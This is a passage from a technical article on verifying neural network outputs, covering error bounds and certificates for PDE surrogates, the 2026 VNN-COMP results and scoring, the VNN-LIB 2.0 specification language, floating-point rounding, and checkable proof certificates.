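| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.94 | 0.372 | 0.0049 |
| Helmholtz | 0.283 | 18.0 | 0.0007 |
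| Burgers | 0.270 | 1.02 | 0.0024 |

The one-dimensional Poisson equation is the rod's equation with heating that varies along its length. The boundary error was at most 0.0024, so the formula gives 0.0024 + 0.1105/8 = 0.0162, about five times the measured error.

For the Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, which describes waves, the proven error bound is about 26,000 times the measured error, even though the residual bound is almost exact. The test case is close to resonance. A residual shaped like a wave of frequency ω changes the solution by the residual divided by ω² − κ². If that difference is 0.01, a residual of 0.1 produces an error of 10. The error bound must cover the worst possible residual shape, which this network's residual evidently did not have.

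Output bounds can be computed for large models if the input is fixed. Hsiang and colleagues bounded one six-hour forecast from a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, proving that its highest predicted temperature anywhere in a rectangle around California was at most 47.24 °C. The highest value on the forecast grid was 47.19 °C. The calculation took 3.6 hours on one GPU. The bound applies only to the forecast, so the actual temperature could be higher, and it depends on how they filled in the input between grid points. They leave rounding errors in the network calculations to future work.

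The residual and error proofs also cover one input function at a time. They hold at every position, but each new heating pattern needs another run. Runs took between half a minute and nine minutes for the four equations in the table. A user who has to check every output separately may prefer a check that does not involve the network.

### A certificate for each output

In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) has the surrogate, or any other solver, return evidence with its answer. A small independent program then turns the evidence into guaranteed bounds. Unlike bound propagation, this program doesn't need the network's weights, only the output and a written statement of the equation.

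The test problem comes from a heart treatment in which an electrode destroys tissue with a strong electric field. The main output is the impedance, the voltage divided by the current, which is about 94 ohms (Ω) in the standard case. The evidence is a voltage at every point, with the correct values at the electrode and the ground, and a current that conserves charge exactly. Both can otherwise be inaccurate.

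Two classical principles of physics turn these guesses into a lower and an upper bound. Suppose 10 V is applied across a 1 Ω resistor in series with a parallel pair of 2 Ω and 6 Ω resistors. The pair is equivalent to 1.5 Ω, so the total resistance is 2.5 Ω and the voltage across the pair is 6 V.

- Guess that the voltage across the pair is 5.8 V. The resistors would then use 4.2²/1 + 5.8²/2 + 5.8²/6 = 40.07 watts. Among all voltages that match the 10 V supply, the true ones use the least power (Dirichlet's principle). The real power is therefore at most 40.07 watts, and the impedance is at least 10²/40.07 = 2.496 Ω.
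- Guess that a current of 1 ampere divides into 0.7 and 0.3 in the pair. The power is then 1 + 2·0.7² + 6·0.3² = 2.52 watts. Among all currents that conserve charge, the true ones use the least power (Thomson's principle). At 1 ampere the power in watts equals the impedance in ohms, so the impedance is at most 2.52 Ω.

The impedance is therefore between 2.496 and 2.52 Ω, however the guesses were made. The guessed voltage was 3% off, but the lower bound is only 0.2% off, because the error in each bound is proportional to the square of the error in the guess.

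In *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026), the checker first confirms that the voltages match the specification and the current conserves charge, then computes both energies with rigorous rounding. The specification and basic checker together take about 1,000 lines of Python, plus existing numerical libraries. A related theorem bounds the average field strength in each small ring of tissue, so the checker can label the ring as destroyed, spared or undecided.

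The method can also detect when a solver is solving the wrong equation. Dovelos put five one-line bugs, such as swapping the conductivities of blood and tissue, into a correct conventional solver. Engineers commonly check a solver by refining its grid and seeing whether the answer converges. All five faulty versions passed that test because each converged to the solution of its own wrong problem, but the checker caught them all.

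### Inside and outside the training range

Dovelos compared the certificates with conformal intervals, which add a statistical error margin to predictions. To get a 90% interval, an engineer measures the model's errors on held-out examples and picks a margin that covers slightly more than 90% of them. With 20 examples, the usual choice is the 19th smallest error. A new prediction will fall within this margin of the truth at least 90% of the time on average, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the examples.

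The first two surrogates in the table are reduced-order models, in which a small network predicts how to combine a few precomputed field patterns. One takes the ratio of blood to tissue conductivity as its input, and the other also takes the electrode's length. The third is an FNO with the same two inputs. Widths are relative to the impedance.

| Surrogate | Tests | Width of proven interval | Conformal intervals containing the truth |
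|---|---|---|---|
| One input, inside training range | 6 | at most 0.002% | 5 |
| One input, outside | 6 | 0.8–15% | 0 |
| Two inputs, inside | 12 | at most 0.0019% | 12 |
| Two inputs, outside | 8 | 0.27–25% | 0 |
| FNO, inside | 12 | 0.57–0.84% | not reported |
| FNO, outside | 8 | 9–4,200% | not reported |

Every proven interval contained the true impedance. Outside the training range these intervals widened, a sign that the prediction is poor. The conformal intervals stayed narrow there, and the errors were at least nine times their margins. The conformal guarantee does not cover those inputs. An engineer could refuse to use a model outside its training range if it had only one or two input variables, but with the 216 loads of the Airbus surrogate it is much harder to tell whether a new case resembles the training cases.

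The FNO's first version used the checker's grid, whose cells are as thin as a nanometer near the electrode's corners. Its median voltage error was only 0.36 millivolts on a 1 V field. But an error of 0.1 millivolts across one nanometer creates a false field of 100,000 volts per meter, so the proven intervals were at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance. The ripple on the heated rod causes the same problem, because a small error in a value can mean a large error in its slope. Dovelos got the FNO's result by moving its output to a mesh without long thin cells, training it on the energy of the error and doubling the number of wave frequencies in each direction.

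Even then, the surrogate saved little time. A prediction took 0.27 seconds and a conventional solver took 0.7 seconds, and each result needed the same 1.1-second check. The solver's interval was at least 200,000 times narrower. For certified surrogates, any substantial time savings would have to come from larger problems, where solving takes much longer than checking. The energy principles in this form also apply only to linear, steady-state equations, so they do not cover the Burgers or weather examples.

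A certificate is available only after the surrogate has produced an output, so it can trigger a switch to a conventional solver but can't establish in advance that the surrogate will be accurate. For some inputs, though, a few certificates can cover a whole range of values. The requirements on the voltages and currents don't involve the conductivities, so a weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid. Dovelos combined 17 conventional solutions in this way to prove that, at 1,000 V, the electrode destroys tissue to a depth between 3.50 and 3.75 mm, to the resolution of the 0.25 mm rings, for every conductivity ratio from 1.7 to 3.75. The proof assumes that a field of 700 volts per centimeter is lethal, a threshold that has to come from experiments on tissue.

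## 2020 to 2026: the verification competition, its specification language and its latest results

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on problems they chose. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, runs many tools on the same problems and on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Proposed benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for go into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track.

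A tool earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes, and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

### How much of the competition concerns quantities

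The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks. The count below is based on the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. A benchmark goes under "quantities" if its networks are meant to output a quantity and its properties limit that quantity or compare its values at different inputs. It goes under "labels" if most of its properties concern which class, object or advisory the network picks. Networks generated only to test verifiers are counted separately.

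| Kind of output | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 9 | 598 |
| Labels | 16 | 2,728 |
| Artificial test networks | 3 | 192 |
| Unclear | 2 | 100 |

ACAS Xu is classified under labels because 141 of its 186 instances compare scores, although the other 45 limit a single score. The six benchmarks in the extended track had no published descriptions, so they could be classified only by name, and two of the names didn't give enough information to do this.

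About one instance in six concerns a quantity. Sentence classification alone has 1,080 instances, nearly twice as many as all the quantities together.

### What the first specification language left out

The tools read networks in the common ONNX file format and properties in the VNN-LIB language. The first version of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output. It could express that a valve command stays between two fixed numbers or that a label stays the same, but not an output limit that depends on the input, a physical rule involving sines, or a comparison of two runs.

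Benchmark designers got around this by changing the network. For the taxiing aircraft, they copied the inputs to the output layer, and for power flow they built the constraint equations into the network. To compare two runs, they merged two copies of a network into one file.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that when networks are merged into one file for verification, the file a tool verifies is not the one the engineer deploys. A tool also can't detect that the two halves of a merged file are the same network, so it can't reuse the bounds from one half in the other. In their new version of the language, a query can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and specify that two of them are equal. It can also specify that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which is useful for comparing a network with a compressed version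 of itself. Queries can refer to values in hidden layers too.

The first version of the specification language had no exact grammar, and different tools accepted different dialects. Roy and colleagues gave version 2.0 a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means, and checked the whole standard for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant.

### Two properties in VNN-LIB 2.0

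A query describes a counterexample, so the property is proven if a solver shows that none exists. For the ten-sensor valve network, whose command must stay between 20% and 90%, the query is as follows, apart from an opening line that gives the language version:

```
(declare-network valve
  (declare-input X real [10])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
; the same line for X[1] to X[9]
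(assert (or (< Y[0] 20.0) (> Y[0] 90.0)))
```

The first assertions define the input region, and the last one specifies a command outside the limits. Ten readings of 1 satisfy all of them, so this network fails.

The rule that more insulin never raises predicted glucose needs two copies of the network. In the earlier example, the first input is the current level, between 100 and 200 mg/dL, and the second is the dose, up to 5 units:

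```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output P real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output Q real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] 100.0) (<= A[0] 200.0)))
(assert (== B[0] A[0]))
(assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= B[1] 5.0)))
(assert (>= B[1] A[1]))
(assert (> Q[0] P[0]))
```

The query is satisfied when the second copy has the same glucose level and at least as much insulin but gives the higher prediction. The earlier counterexample, with doses of 3 and 3.1 units at a glucose level of 100, satisfies it.

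The specification language still cannot express some of the rules in earlier sections. It has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sines or cosines, so the power-flow designers would have to keep those inside the network or describe voltages by coordinates, as Giraud and colleagues did. It also cannot refer to a network's derivatives, so it cannot express the residual of a differential equation. Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add derivatives.

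Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track was available in both versions of the specification language, while four in the extended track were available only in the new one. Tools that did not support a construct in the new version used the old version if the benchmark had one.

### The 2026 results

The table shows how many instances each of the four highest-scoring regular-track tools solved, by proof or counterexample, in the nine benchmarks about quantities. The last two rows are from the extended track, which NeuralSAT did not enter.

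| Benchmark | Instances | α-β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Taxiing controller against linear formulas | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Distance from generated images (cGAN) | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Lyapunov stability of a drone | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
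| AC power flow | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |

The winner, α-β-CROWN, solved 596 of the 598 instances. Other tools did nearly as well on some benchmarks but solved few instances on others. Seven tools solved all 62 remaining-life instances. Only two solved all 80 Lyapunov instances; the next best tool found nine counterexamples, and none of the other tools proved any instance. On power flow, the third-best tool solved 48 instances, 20 fewer than the winner.

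Vibecheck, a new program written largely by an AI coding agent, came second overall. It scored 2,278.6 points in the regular track, against the winner's 2,344.0, and received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

NN4Sys, the largest of the nine, covers networks used inside computer systems, such as learned database indexes. A database keeps its records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and an index finds the position of a given key. A learned index replaces the usual search tree with a network that predicts the position, and the database then searches nearby. If a table has a million records and the prediction is proven never to be off by more than 100 positions, the database can always find the key within a range of 201 records. That search takes at most 8 steps, compared with 20 for the whole table.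 Without the proof, the database might miss a record or need a slower fallback search.

The limits on the output come from the data, because the correct position of every stored key is known. As with Zakrzewski's fuel table, the acceptable output depends on the input. In the usual design, a first network selects which of several others to use. The verification tools couldn't easily handle that selection, so the designers trained one larger network instead. Other NN4Sys networks estimate how many records a query will match or select the quality of a video stream. Some of these must be monotone, since a broader query can't match fewer records.

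Results on images were more mixed. The best tool solved 160 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100 and 178 of 200 on TinyImageNet, both sets of photographs. On traffic signs, the best tool found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any property. On a new set called Challenging Certified Training, the winner solved 38 of 60 instances.

These scores depend at least as much on how the designers picked the instances as on the kind of output, so they do not show that quantities are easier to verify than labels. The designers of the two photograph benchmarks had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove. For Challenging Certified Training, the designer ran α-β-CROWN on 60,000 properties, of which only 5% timed out at 1,000 seconds, and then drew 18 of the 60 instances from those timeouts.

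### What a full score means

A solved instance may mean that the tool found a counterexample, not that it proved the property. All 50 properties of monotonic ACAS Xu turned out to be false, so the four tools with full scores each found 50 counterexamples. In the remaining-life benchmark, tools solve all 62 instances, but 17 of the properties (27%) are false. Engineers should be told this failure rate along with the solve rate.

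Several of the networks are small. Ladner and colleagues list 275 parameters for the Lyapunov network and 1,000 to 4,000 for the safety certificates. But size is not the whole explanation, because some of the image generators have 68 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million. The number of inputs that can vary often matters more. The generators have only five inputs. The remaining-life networks have hundreds, but the stability problems let only 2 to 16 of them change, so full marks on that benchmark don't show that a tool could verify a network over a bearing's whole operating range.

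The people who propose the properties also decide how hard they are, and some of them compete. The α-β-CROWN team proposed NN4Sys and the Lyapunov benchmark, and solved every instance of both. Bak helped propose the taxiing and image-generator benchmarks, on which Vibecheck did as well as any tool. This overlap means that the benchmarks lean toward questions the leading methods can answer, although it is natural in a small field and every entrant can download the problems in advance. The remaining-life problems have also been in the competition since 2022, so entrants have had plenty of time to tune their tools to them. Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce tuning in future years.

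However, the time limits averaged less than half a minute for each Lyapunov instance and about ten minutes for each power-flow instance. A company certifying one controller could let a tool run for a week, so PyRAT's result of 8 out of 80 may understate what it can do.

The scores also do not distinguish proof from very good testing. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches near the highest and lowest values, and declares a property proven if the range it has found stays within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound, since the true range may be wider. It still got full marks on the taxiing benchmark, where it declared 59 properties proven. On the image generators, it gave two wrong answers, and the penalties wiped out its score.

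### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even a sound proof usually concerns a slightly different function from the one that runs on the machine. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while deployed networks typically use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

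(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. The verifier's own bounds also contain rounding error, as LeCates and Wu acknowledge.

Rounding errors usually do little harm when the output is a quantity. Near 90, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000008 apart, and a valve open to 90.00001% is no more dangerous than one open to 90%. If the limit is 90%, an engineer can prove that the output stays within 89.9% and leave 0.1 percentage points for rounding, as long as somebody has checked that the rounding errors can't add up to that much. A label has no such margin, because even a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

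In VNN-LIB 2.0, the type given in a query specifies which arithmetic the answer must cover. The type `float32` means the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. The type `real`, used in both examples above, lets the solver treat numbers as exact, and the user accepts that the answer may not hold for the running code. Roy and colleagues included `real` because many existing solvers could not otherwise take part. PyRAT's developers say that their tool does account for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

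Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted an input that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within its region. The organizers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment and sort the results:

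- If the output really breaks the limit, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but nobody else loses any.
- Otherwise the answer is wrong.

Suppose the valve command's true maximum is 89.99995%. A tool that proves the 90% limit earns 10 points, and so does a tool that returns the input producing that maximum as a counterexample. Something like this probably happened with cruise control. The winner proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. At least one property was therefore both proved and refuted, but no tool was penalized.

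### How often the tools were wrong

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, largely because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it had found. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and five others had between 1 and 14, including the winner with one. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Excluding Agate's, only three penalties were on the benchmarks about quantities.

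That is encouraging, but the count includes only errors that were detected. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

Two of the artificial benchmarks are designed to catch such mistakes. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers, much like the networks in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, received 14 penalties on it. Rounding may be the cause, because a genuine counterexample to one of these puzzles meets its limits exactly. The other hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them, and NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it.

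On an image benchmark, the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 robustness properties of two vision transformers, in about one second per property. The next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT had ten penalties on other benchmarks. The scores are consistent with either a much better method for this kind of network or a bug in ACT.

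### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but accepting a verifier's claim of proof currently means trusting thousands of lines of code, which in Vibecheck's case an AI agent largely wrote. The remedy is for the verifier to output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

For the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), branch and bound needed two cases to prove that f never exceeds 1. A certificate could list both cases with the inequality that proves each one, which is ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1 when the first neuron is on and ReLU(x − 1) ≥ 0 when it is off.

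The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the inequalities add up. It can do this with exact fractions, so rounding in the original search doesn't affect the check. The check also doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the inequalities, so a bug in that search can make the certificate invalid but can't make a false property pass. Certificates can be long, because if the search splits the problem into a million cases, the certificate has to cover all of them.

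Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on verifiers that produce proofs. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal, and Roy and colleagues have received proposals for a standard certificate format. Their formal definition of a query would also make it possible to prove a certificate checker correct. The vancomycin controller's safety theorem assumes that the solver's answer is correct, and a checked certificate could replace that assumption. The proof would still apply only to exact arithmetic unless the certificate also accounted for rounding in the deployed network.
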